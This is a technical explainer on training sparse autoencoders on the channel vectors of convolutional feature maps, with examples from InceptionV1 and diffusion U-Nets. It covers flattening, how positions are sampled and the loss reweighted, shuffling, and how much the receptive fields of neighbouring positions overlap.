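# Treating spatial positions of convolutional feature maps as training samples for sparse autoencoders

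## What does it mean to treat each position as a training sample?

A convolutional neural network applies the same learned filters at every position in an image. Each layer outputs a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each position. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the inner activity of an already trained network, hoping to break that activity into parts a person can recognise, such as a curve at a certain angle or the landing gear of an aircraft. The method spread from work on language models, where every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector. A convolutional network has no tokens, so researchers usually use grid positions instead. They feed the autoencoder one position's vector at a time and discard its location in the image.

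### One image, 196 vectors

InceptionV1 is a good example because interpretability researchers have worked on it for years. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) introduced this image classifier under the name GoogLeNet. The network takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. At layers 4a, 4b and 4c, in the middle of the network, the grid has shrunk to 14 × 14 cells, each holding 512 numbers.

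Where do the numbers come from? Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the output of an ordinary convolutional layer as

$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^\top x_{i,j},\ 0).$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the patch of the layer's input centred on position $(i,j)$, and $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$. The layer takes the weighted sum of the patch and replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU). The weights don't depend on position, so filter $k$ computes the same function at every position.

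The outputs of one filter across the grid form a channel. All the channels for one image form the feature map, a block of height $H$, width $W$ and depth $C$ (here 14 × 14 × 512). Some authors, including Lin and colleagues, use "feature map" for the grid of a single channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the block as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. The 512 numbers along the channel axis at one position are the channel vector of that position, so each image gives 14 × 14 = 196 channel vectors. As *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* puts it, a convolutional network has "not just one activation vector per layer per image", because it evaluates the same neurons on each of many overlapping patches.

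A channel vector can be a stack of outputs from filters of different sizes. At layer 4a, 192 of the 512 numbers come from filters that cover a single cell of the layer's input, 208 from 3 × 3 filters, 48 from 5 × 5 filters and 64 from a pooling branch.

### The sparse autoencoder

Studying the 512 channels of such a layer one at a time often fails, because a single channel can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in the 512-dimensional space. If that is right, researchers should look for these directions instead of interpreting individual channels.

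A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for them by learning to rebuild its input from a few ingredients. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, an encoder turns a channel vector $x$ into a longer vector $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

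Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent. Each latent corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its direction or atom, and the columns together form the dictionary. The decoder's output is therefore a weighted sum of atoms plus a constant. There are usually many more latents than channels. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), which covers layers 4a to 4e, used sixteen times as many latents as channels, or 8,192 for 512 channels.

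With that many latents, rebuilding the input is easy and proves nothing. The training loss therefore also charges for using them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the activations, weighted by $\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every atom at one, because otherwise the model could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the atoms longer and the activations smaller.

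As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks activations. Suppose one latent is active, its atom has length one, and the true strength of its feature is $a$. The loss for an activation $z$ is then $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$ (provided $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$), so the optimal activation is always below the true strength. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) concludes that reported activations systematically understate how strongly a feature is present.

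The main alternative, used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), avoids this with a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero. Because the encoder enforces sparsity directly, the loss is the reconstruction error alone. However, a latent that stops making the top $k$ also stops receiving any training signal and can stay inactive permanently. Implementations usually add a small auxiliary loss to revive such latents.

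Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, gives an example of an SAE separating features in a convolutional network. A neuron in an earlier layer responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three latents: one for each orientation, and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a higher L1 penalty. The double-curve latent weakened and the single-curve latents grew stronger. This example is not a systematic test, but it also shows that what an SAE finds depends in part on the L1 penalty.

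### Flattening, and the way back

An SAE takes one vector at a time, but the network outputs a block with four axes: $N$ images, $C$ channels, $H$ rows and $W$ columns. Flattening turns this block into a list of vectors. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) describes the steps for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network whose last feature map has 768 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. First, the channel axis moves to the end, so $C \times H \times W$ becomes $H \times W \times C$. Then the two spatial axes merge, which leaves 49 rows of 768 numbers for each image. Stacking the rows from all images gives a table with $N \times H \times W$ rows and $C$ columns. For 1,000 images at layer 4a of InceptionV1, the table has 196,000 rows and 512 columns.

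The first step matters because software commonly stores all 196 values of channel 1, then all 196 of channel 2, and so on. Cutting this sequence straight into rows of 512 produces a table with the right shape, but its rows don't correspond to positions. The first row, for example, contains all of channel 1, all of channel 2 and 120 values of channel 3.

After flattening, only the order of the table's rows preserves the coordinates. Counting from zero, the vector at row $h$ and column $w$ of image $n$ is in table row $n \cdot 196 + h \cdot 14 + w$. Training code normally shuffles the table, which removes this information too. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) describes each training sample as a single vector, "disregarding the information about its spatial position". It applies the same method to feature maps with 16 × 16 positions and 1,280 channels, taken from an image generator that combines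 convolutions with attention (a mechanism through which distant positions can exchange information).

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write the table as a matrix $A$ and the task as finding codes $Z$ and a dictionary $D$ such that $A \approx ZD^\top$. SAEs, k-means clustering, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation all fit this template, each with its own constraints on $Z$ and $D$. The order of the rows does not matter in any of them.

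Although an image's channel vectors are separate samples during training, researchers can put their codes back into a grid afterwards. They run all the vectors through the trained encoder in a known order and return each code to its vector's position. With 8,192 latents, the 196 codes from a 14 × 14 grid become 8,192 maps of that size, one for each latent. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where the data are one vector per pixel, likewise describes a latent's activations over all pixels as a map. The restored grid also allows experiments on the network. Sharma set a chosen latent to zero, either at the one position where it was strongest or at all 49 positions in the image, then decoded the result and ran the rest of the classifier on it.

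### The same thing as a 1 × 1 convolution

There is another way to describe a position-wise SAE, meaning one that encodes each channel vector without its neighbours, and it needs no flattening at all. Write out the encoder for latent $m$ at position $(h, w)$:

$$z_{m,h,w} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{C} W_{m,c}\,(x_{c,h,w} - b_c) + b'_m\Big).$$

The sum runs over channels only, so the output at position $(h, w)$ depends only on the input at that position. The weights $W_{m,c}$ are the same at every position, so this is a convolution whose filters are one cell wide and one cell high. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* describes such a layer as a fully connected layer applied at every pixel with the same weights. Its code example flattens the grid, multiplies by a matrix, and restores the grid, and the output matches that of the convolution up to rounding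 error.

An SAE on flattened vectors is equivalent to a 1 × 1 convolutional encoder followed by a 1 × 1 convolutional decoder. In the example, the encoder turns a 512 × 14 × 14 block into an 8,192 × 14 × 14 block, and the decoder maps it back to 512 × 14 × 14. The training loss is also the same, because averaging over the rows of the table includes the same terms as averaging over the cells of the grids. The equivalence holds for TopK as long as it selects $k$ latents separately at each position.

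Two things follow. The SAE has about 4.2 million weights in the encoder and as many in the decoder, however large the grid, and every position shares them. And the word "convolutional" on its own promises nothing about neighbours. An autoencoder with 1 × 1 filters is formally convolutional and still encodes each cell alone. Information from the next cell enters the code only with wider filters, or with some other link between positions. (The channel vectors themselves do contain information about their surroundings, because the layers below have already combined neighbouring pixels.)

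BatchTopK, a popular variant used by Cywiński and Deja, breaks the equivalence during training. It keeps the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ vectors, so some vectors can have more than others. Which latents are kept at one position therefore depends on the other vectors in the batch.

### Two meanings of "independent"

People who say that this practice treats positions as independent may mean either of two things, and the consequences differ.

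Treating each position as a training sample can mean treating it as statistically independent, so that knowing one sample tells you nothing about another. Channel vectors from the same photograph are not independent, because if one cell shows grass, the next probably does too. The 196,000 rows from 1,000 images therefore carry less information than 196,000 rows from 196,000 different images would. Effective sample size measures how much less.

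It is tempting to conclude that correlated samples must also pull the SAE towards the wrong dictionary. They need not. Let $\ell(x; \theta)$ be the loss on one channel vector for an SAE with weights $\theta$, and let $P$ be the number of positions. The quantity that training is supposed to minimise is the expected loss on a random position of a random image:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}\Big[\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \ell(x_p; \theta)\Big].$$

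Training uses the average over $N$ actual images instead. If those images are fair draws from the population, the expected value of the average is $L(\theta)$ for any fixed $\theta$, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations even when the terms depend on one another. Likewise, the expected gradient of the average, which training uses to adjust the weights, is the gradient of $L(\theta)$. Correlation does change how far the average over a particular set of images tends to stray from $L(\theta)$.

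Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 196 vectors from each image were identical. The average loss over the table would then exactly equal the average loss over a table with one row per image, and the same weights would minimise both. The 195 extra copies of each vector would leave the objective unchanged and add no information, so a researcher who reported 196,000 samples from 1,000 images would really have 1,000.

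The argument holds only for fixed weights. Training picks weights that suit the training images, and with few images it can fit their quirks. Because positions within an image are correlated, a large number of vectors can hide how few images there are. Correlation also means that if vectors from one image end up in both the training set and the test set, the test loss will look better than it should. Sharma avoids this by dividing the images before extracting the vectors. The argument also requires positions to be sampled fairly. Many researchers favour positions with large activations, which changes the objective because those positions count for more. Mixing image sizes also changes it if larger images contribute more positions. These weighting effects would occur even with perfectly independent samples. BatchTopK is a real exception to the argument, because the loss on one vector depends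 on the other vectors in the batch. A batch from ten whole images can therefore give a different expected loss from a batch of the same size drawn from many images.

Positions are also "independent" in how the model treats them. The loss of a position-wise SAE is a sum of separate terms, one for each position, and no term compares the codes at neighboring positions. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove the corresponding fact for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches. They show that rearranging the patches, together with their codes, leaves the loss unchanged. The proof requires only that the loss be a sum over positions, so it also applies to a convolutional grid. Suppose two explanations of a lawn have equal reconstruction error and equal sparsity, but one uses a single "grass" latent throughout and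 the other switches at random between two latents that can each represent the grass. The loss is the same for both. Whether this harms the learned features is an empirical question, but any harm would come from the objective rather than from the amount of data.

Drawing statistically independent samples and making the SAE account for neighbouring positions are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. If a researcher takes one random position from each of 196,000 images, the samples are independent draws, but the SAE still encodes each position without its neighbours, and its loss still does not reward consistent codes across a lawn. Adding a loss term that rewards agreement between adjacent codes would link the positions, but if the data still came from only 1,000 photographs, positions from the same photograph would remain statistically dependent.

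## How do researchers pick the positions they train on?

After flattening, every position of every image can be a training sample. Some researchers use them all, while others keep one or ten per image, chosen at random or by the size of their activations. The choice matters because a dictionary has a limited number of atoms, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss on the sampled vectors.

### Before sparse autoencoders

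Researchers were flattening feature maps years before they trained SAEs on them. In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) stacked all the positions from a set of images into one table and applied non-negative matrix factorisation. This method keeps the codes and the dictionary non-negative, which suits layers that end in a ReLU. The dictionary holds only a few directions, and the codes can be reshaped into heat maps over the images. Collins and colleagues call the flattened table a "bag of features" because the order of its rows doesn't matter. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) describes the same flattening in ICE, a later method for explaining convolutional classifiers.

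Collins and colleagues did not need to sample positions. In one experiment, their sets contained between 5 and 41 pictures, so even with 196 positions per picture, the largest set would give only about 8,000 rows. They also warn that a factorisation with a single direction can highlight the background instead of the object that the pictures share, which is unsurprising if background fills most of the grid and every position counts equally.

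*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* went to the other extreme, keeping only one random position per image. The team wanted to map what a layer of InceptionV1 commonly represents, so variety across images mattered more than coverage of any one image. They ran a million random photographs from ImageNet, InceptionV1's training set, through the network and avoided the edges of the grid because of "boundary effects". In practice, 100,000 vectors were often enough. Random sampling was important because the map can size each cell by its number of vectors to show how common that kind of activation is. Favouring large activations would have made some cells too large and others too small.

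### Five designs

The choice of positions for training SAEs mostly varies by type of network. The two studies of InceptionV1 select a subset of positions, while three studies of image generators use all of them.

Gorton drew 10 positions from each ImageNet image, with probability proportional to activation magnitude. Most positions in InceptionV1 produce small activations, for example on backgrounds, and Gorton did not want to use much of the training compute on them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* gives the same reason for a stricter rule, which keeps only the 10 vectors with the highest norm (length) in each image. On a 14 × 14 grid, that rule discards 186 of the 196 positions.

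The image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, usually with a U-Net. This network shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, studied SDXL Turbo, which can generate an image in one step. They generated images from 1.5 million text prompts and kept all 16 × 16 positions, which gave 384 million vectors for each of the four blocks they studied. Cywiński and Deja also kept all 256 positions, from 81,600 prompts and 50 denoising steps, or about 1.04 billion vectors per block assuming one image per prompt. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, used every position of the 8 × 8 grid at the U-Net's narrowest point. They argue that this greatly increases the number of "effective training samples", but that depends on how much the 64 positions repeat one another.

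| Study | Network | Positions kept | Training vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton | InceptionV1, five early layers | 10 per image, favouring large activations | 5 billion, counting repeats |
| *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* | InceptionV1, layers 4a to 4e | The 10 with the highest norm in each image | About 1 billion per SAE |
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo, four blocks | All 256 | 384 million per block |
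| Cywiński and Deja | Stable Diffusion v1.5, two blocks | All 256, at each of 50 steps | About 1.04 billion per block |
| He and colleagues | Several diffusion U-Nets | All 64 | 4,096 per training step |

The totals are not comparable as amounts of data. Gorton's 5 billion includes about 500 passes over the same dataset. Cywiński and Deja's billion vectors include the same position of the same image at 50 stages of denoising, which are unlikely to provide 50 independent samples. When Surkov and colleagues ran their SAEs over several denoising steps, the active latents settled quickly and then overlapped heavily from one step to the next. The number of stages He and colleagues used is unclear, because they report 50 timesteps in the main text and a single fixed one in the supplement.

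The networks also differ in how much of the image a position's channel vector can reflect. In a plain convolutional network, the vector depends only on a limited region. Diffusion U-Nets also contain attention layers. In the blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied, self-attention connects every position with every other, and cross-attention gives them all access to the same text prompt. One vector can therefore contain information from anywhere in the image, so findings about how positions relate in these U-Nets may not hold for InceptionV1.

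Keeping every position takes a lot of storage. Each vector in SDXL Turbo has 1,280 numbers, so 384 million of them take up about a terabyte per block at two bytes per number. It also leaves the problem of backgrounds. BatchTopK reduced this problem for Cywiński and Deja by giving detailed patches more active latents than backgrounds, with an average of 32 per position, but every position still counts in the loss.

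### What uneven sampling does to the loss

The training objective in the previous section gave each of an image's $P$ positions the same weight, $1/P$. If the sampler instead picks position $p$ with probability $q_p$, the expected loss becomes

$$L_q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}\Big[\sum_{p=1}^{P} q_p\,\ell(x_p;\theta)\Big].$$

Each position's loss now has a weight equal to its chance of selection. For sampling in proportion to magnitude, the weight is

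$$q_p = \frac{\lVert x_p\rVert}{\sum_{r=1}^{P}\lVert x_r\rVert}.$$

If an image has four positions whose vectors have norms 1, 1, 1 and 7, the norms add up to 10, so sampling in proportion to norm gives each weak position 10% of the draws and the strong one 70%. The shares are somewhat more even if the sampler never picks the same position twice in one image. Uniform sampling would give each position 25%, and keeping only the position with the highest norm would give the strong one 100%.

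Even with uniform sampling, squared error gives more weight to large vectors. If the SAE gets every vector wrong by the same percentage, the squared errors are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 : 49. The strong position, whose vector is seven times as long as each of the others, then accounts for 49/52 of the total.

| Sampling rule | Draws for each weak position | Draws for the strong position | Strong position's share of the squared error |
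|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 94% |
| Proportional to norm | 10% | 70% | 99% |
| Highest norm only | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If relative errors are equal, a position's influence grows with the square of its norm under uniform sampling and with the cube under proportional sampling. This partly supports the compute argument, because the weak positions already had little influence on the dictionary, so sampling them less often saves compute and does only modest harm. But in the example, their combined share of the loss falls from about 6% to under 1%, which makes the dictionary even less likely to learn atoms for them.

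Lei and Yao (2026) faced the same bias in *SharedSAE* when they trained one dictionary on four blocks of a diffusion U-Net. They divided each block's vectors by a scale based on that block's average norm so that blocks with larger activations wouldn't dominate the learning. This gives the blocks a similar scale, but strong positions still have larger norms than weak ones in the same block. Removing that difference would require rescaling each vector by its own norm.

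How positions are sampled can change the dictionary when they compete for atoms, because an atom used for dog fur is not available for gravel. If one set of SAE weights minimised the loss at every position, it would remain optimal under any sampling rule. With 8,192 latents and a varied set of photographs, some competition is very likely, but how much it changes the dictionary has to be tested.

The weights also depend on the rest of the image. A vector of norm 1 gets 10% of the draws in the example, but it would get 25% in an image where all four norms were 1. Likewise, a patch of grass that misses the top ten in a photograph of a dog may make it in a photograph of an empty field. Top-norm selection therefore excludes grass only where enough other positions in the same image have larger activations.

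### Correcting the weights

A researcher can sample strong positions more often and still train on the uniform objective. The standard technique is to multiply each sampled loss by $(1/P)/q_p$, the position's probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual sampling probability. In the example, this ratio is 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 for a weak position and 0.25/0.70 ≈ 0.36 for the strong one. With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 49, the uniform average is 13. Uncorrected proportional sampling gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 49 = 34.6. With the correction, the expected loss is 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 17.5 = 13, which equals the uniform average.

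The correction can also make training steadier. In this example, the variance of a single sampled loss is 432 with uniform sampling and about 47 with proportional sampling and corrected weights, because the proportional sampler usually picks the position that contributes most to the average. The size of the reduction depends on the assumed losses, and steady training depends on the variance of the gradient rather than of the loss. Still, the example shows that researchers can save compute without changing the objective. Gorton doesn't describe such a correction, so the SAEs in that study presumably minimise the reweighted loss.

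Reweighting can't correct for top-norm selection, because positions with no chance of selection never contribute a loss, and the ratio for them would require dividing by zero. The only remedy is to give those positions some chance of selection, for instance by taking five of the ten vectors by norm and five at random from the rest.

Researchers don't have to weight positions uniformly, though. Someone who wants to understand how a classifier recognises dogs may reasonably care more about dogs than about lawns. But results from a selective sample don't necessarily hold for the whole grid. A latent that is active only at the strong position is active in 70% of the proportional draws but at only 25% of positions. Reconstruction error may likewise be low on the selected vectors and high elsewhere. And if a researcher puts the codes of a top-norm SAE back into a 14 × 14 grid, 186 of the 196 cells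 correspond to vectors that the selection rule would have left out of training.

Gorton's main findings are fairly safe from this problem because they are examples of interpretable features, including curve detectors that fill gaps between known ones, and an example remains valid even if the sampling made it easier to find. The sampling is more likely to distort claims about what a layer mostly represents. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* reports that the 5 × 5 filters in layers 4b to 4e specialise mainly in animal-related features. Animals are common in ImageNet, and if they also tend to produce large activations, the top-norm rule would increase their share of the training data. The specialisation may well be real, but an SAE trained on random positions would be a useful check.

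### Does a large norm mark an object?

Both InceptionV1 studies assume that small activations mostly come from the background. That is plausible for a network trained to classify objects, but neither study reports how often its selected positions fall on an object.

The assumption fails in some vision transformers. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), Varma, Rufail and colleagues examined DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. Earlier work had found that a small number of its patch vectors have abnormally large norms and tend to lie in uninformative background regions. One hypothesis is that the network reuses these patches to store information about the whole image. Varma and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms. A vision-language model then captioned the patches that most activated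 each latent, mostly describing background and texture.

They also switched off the five most active latents in each case and measured how much the network's later representation changed. For the high-norm patches, its cosine similarity to the original fell by only 0.31%, compared with 0.65% for an SAE trained on all patches. In an image of 256 patches, the 2.37% with high norms would be about six, so if a rule kept the ten patches with the highest norms, more than half would be these unusual ones. The tests covered one layer of a small DINOv2 model, and a plain convolutional network has no attention that could reuse a patch of sky in this way. But a researcher who applies the top-norm rule from InceptionV1 to a transformer could collect the backgrounds that the rule was supposed to avoid.

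### Has anyone compared the choices?

None of the five SAE studies in the table compares one way of choosing positions with another. Gorton varied the sparsity penalty, and Surkov and colleagues varied the number of latents and how many could be active. A sensible argument about compute supports favouring large activations, but none of these studies measured how that choice affects the dictionary.

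The closest controlled test comes from language models. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors, chosen either at random or by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the vector farthest from those already selected. They kept the language model, the SAE design and the number of vectors the same within each comparison.

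Farthest-point sampling favoured large vectors. For Gemma-2-2B, it raised the average norm by 29% in the selection of 5 million vectors and by 19% in the selection of 50 million, while random sampling left the average unchanged. The SAEs trained on random samples better preserved the language model's predictions when their reconstructions replaced the original activations. They also did better on several tests of whether changing a few latents alters one concept without altering others.

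Farthest-point sampling scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of the matched comparisons. In this test, a language model describes a latent from examples that activate it, and the score measures how well that description predicts the latent's activity on new text. So selecting unusual, high-norm vectors made reconstruction worse but made the latents easier to describe.

This fits the argument about weights and suggests that Gorton's scheme might have a similar benefit and drawback. The evidence is indirect, however, because farthest-point sampling is designed to pick diverse vectors but also picks ones with large norms, so we can't tell from the experiment whether diversity or large norms helped. Before training, Ghosh and colleagues also removed vectors whose norm was more than ten times a reference value, which a top-norm rule would have picked first.

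They also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the vectors learns the same features as one trained on all of them as the amount of data grows. Both SAEs must minimise the same objective with the same weighting, and selection must not depend on the vectors' values. Training must also come close to the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. Choosing positions at random can meet the conditions on sampling. Choosing them by magnitude without correcting the weights does not, so even unlimited data would not guarantee the same dictionary as uniform sampling.

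### Shuffling

Researchers also have to choose the order in which the SAE trains on the vectors. The SAE takes one minibatch of rows from the flattened table at a time, computes the average gradient and adjusts its weights. If the rows remain in their original order, a minibatch of 4,096 vectors from 14 × 14 grids covers only about 21 photographs. One batch may contain a lot of grass and the next a lot of fur, and each will pull the dictionary towards its own few photographs. Shuffling the rows before training mixes vectors from many photographs into every batch.

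Each batch used by He and colleagues contains 64 whole images with 64 positions each, or 4,096 vectors. In the extreme case where all positions in an image produced the same gradient, the batch would average only 64 independent gradients. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent terms, so it would be eight times as large as in a batch of 4,096 unrelated vectors. Positions in real images are not identical, so the actual difference is smaller. By comparison, 4,096 vectors drawn at random from a shuffled collection covering a million images would come from about 4,088 different images on average.

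To shuffle fully, the researcher must either store the vectors or run the network on thousands of images for each batch. A common compromise is to use a buffer. Ghosh and colleagues ran text through a language model, collected its activations in a buffer, drew minibatches from the buffer and then refilled it with activations from new text. A larger buffer brings this closer to a full shuffle.

Shuffling makes the gradient at each training step a better estimate of the gradient over a full pass, but it adds no information. A full pass uses the same vectors in any order, and if the SAE's weights are fixed and the loss treats each vector separately, the gradients add up to the same total. Gorton trained on shuffled activations for about 500 passes, but neither the shuffling nor the repetition added new photographs.

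The proof by Mencattini and colleagues implies that shuffling also does no harm to a position-wise SAE. A loss that compares neighbouring codes needs both neighbours in the same batch, so the researcher can shuffle whole images or small groups of positions but not single positions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses batches that would allow such comparisons. Each training step takes 8 anchor pixels from each of 512 satellite image patches and adds two nearby pixels for every anchor, which makes about 12,000 vectors in small local groups. Another 128 random pixels from each patch bring the batch to about 77,000 vectors.

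## How much do neighbouring positions see in common?

Neighbouring positions in a feature map depend on mostly the same pixels. In layer 3b of InceptionV1, each position depends on a patch of the image up to 91 pixels wide, and the next position's patch begins 8 pixels further along. The two patches therefore share 91% of their width, although this figure doesn't measure how similar the two channel vectors are.

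### Computing the overlap

The receptive field of a position is the region of the input image that can affect it. Two numbers describe the receptive fields at a given layer: their width $r$ in pixels, and the stride $S$, which is the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring fields. For the image itself, both are 1. If layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ cells wide and moves them $s_l$ cells at a time, then

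$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,S_{l-1}, \qquad S_l = s_l\,S_{l-1}.$$

A filter $k_l$ cells wide covers $k_l - 1$ cells beyond the first, each $S_{l-1}$ pixels further along than the last. A filter one cell wide therefore does not enlarge the receptive field. Pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of cells, follow the same rule.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive an equivalent formula and extend it to networks with parallel branches. If the branches line up, the widest path determines the size of the field. In InceptionV1, that path goes through the 5 × 5 filters. With the filter sizes and steps that Szegedy and colleagues list, the first convolution gives $r = 1 + 6 \times 1 = 7$ and $S = 2$, the pooling layer after it gives $r = 7 + 2 \times 2 = 11$ and $S = 4$, and so on:

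| Layer | Filter width / step | Grid | Field width $r$ | Stride $S$ | Width shared with the next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution (conv2d0) | 7 / 2 | 112 × 112 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 (71%) |
| Max pooling | 3 / 2 | 56 × 56 | 11 | 4 | 7/11 (64%) |
| Third convolution (conv2d2) | 3 / 1 | 56 × 56 | 19 | 4 | 15/19 (79%) |
| Max pooling | 3 / 2 | 28 × 28 | 27 | 8 | 19/27 (70%) |
| 3a | 5 / 1 | 28 × 28 | 59 | 8 | 51/59 (86%) |
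| 3b | 5 / 1 | 28 × 28 | 91 | 8 | 83/91 (91%) |
| Max pooling | 3 / 2 | 14 × 14 | 107 | 16 | 91/107 (85%) |
| 4a | 5 / 1 | 14 × 14 | 171 | 16 | 155/171 (91%) |
| 4b | 5 / 1 | 14 × 14 | 235 | 16 | 219/235 (93%) |

Convolutions increase the overlap by widening the receptive fields. These pooling layers reduce it because they double the distance between centres. The last column gives the overlap for neighbours in the same row or column. Diagonal neighbours share the square of that fraction, which is about 83% of the area at 3b.

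At 4a, two positions must be 11 cells apart in some direction before their fields separate, on a grid only 14 cells across. At 4b, no two positions are far enough apart. The field there is wider than the 224-pixel image, so part of it always falls on the padding (the zeros that the network adds around the edges), and almost every pixel can affect a position near the middle. (Szegedy and colleagues give the network's "receptive field" as 224 × 224, but they mean the size of the input.)

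These widths are too large for most channels. At 4a, only the 48 channels from the 5 × 5 filters have a receptive field of 171 pixels. The field is 139 pixels for channels from the 3 × 3 filters and the pooling branch, and 107 for those from the 1 × 1 filters. All three figures assume the widest path through the earlier layers. The narrowest path from the image to 4a covers 43 pixels.

### Shared pixels don't fix the correlation

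Suppose a filter seven pixels wide moves along a single row of pixels in steps of two, as in the first layer but in one dimension. If the pixels are independent Gaussian noise, the correlation between the filter's outputs at neighbouring positions depends only on its weights $w_1, \dots, w_7$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,w_{i+2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i^2}.$$

With the overlap fixed at 5/7, or 71%, the correlation still depends on the filter's weights. If all the weights are 1, the correlation is also 5/7. If the weights are 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, so that the filter responds to stripes two pixels wide, every product in the numerator is −1 and the correlation is −5/7. If only the middle weight is nonzero, the correlation is zero.

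ReLU weakens the two stronger correlations to about 0.65 and −0.40 but doesn't change their signs. So the distance at which a channel's outputs become uncorrelated can differ between channels in the same layer, even when their receptive fields are identical. A filter for fine stripes may give quite different outputs one step apart. InceptionV1's second convolution also has channels that respond to an edge over a range of offsets, and their neighbouring outputs should be more similar.

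Nearby pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and a sky or a lawn can fill half the picture. Positions whose receptive fields share no pixels can therefore have similar channel vectors, so the correlation between two positions can exceed their overlap.

Szegedy and colleagues expected correlated units to cluster within small regions in the lower layers and to spread out in the higher layers, where features are more abstract. They concluded that the proportion of 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters should rise with depth. They offered this as a design argument without measuring it, and the finished network doesn't clearly follow it. Those filters supply 62.5% of the output channels at 3a and 50% at 5b, the last Inception layer.

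### The effective receptive field

A position's receptive field contains every pixel that can affect that position, however weakly. Pixels near the centre of the field usually have far more influence than those near its edge, because more paths through the network connect them to the position. For example, with two stacked layers of filters, each three cells wide, the output depends on five pixels in a row. From left to right, these pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to the output.

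Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove that this profile approaches a Gaussian curve as the number of layers grows. For $n$ layers of filters $k$ cells wide, with equal weights and a step of one, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2 - 1)}{12}},$$

while the full receptive field is $n(k-1) + 1$ pixels wide. With 20 layers of 3-wide filters, the field is 41 pixels wide and $\sigma$ is about 3.7, so roughly 95% of the influence comes from the middle 15 pixels. With 80 layers, the field grows to 161 pixels but the middle stretch only to 29. The region with non-negligible influence, which Luo and colleagues call the effective receptive field, gets wider in pixels but shrinks as a share of the whole.

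The proof covers linear networks with equal or random weights, and it needs further assumptions to handle ReLU. For trained networks, Luo and colleagues measured influence as the gradient of the central output with respect to each input pixel. They trained a ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) to label street scenes. Its receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective receptive field was only about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after.

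In *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a similar concentration in ResNet-101, a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet. They enlarged 50 ImageNet photographs to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and measured each pixel's contribution to the central position of the last feature map. Half of the total contribution came from a central square covering 3.2% of the image, although Araujo and colleagues put the network's full receptive field at 1,027 pixels wide. With 152 layers, the square grew only to 3.9% of the image.

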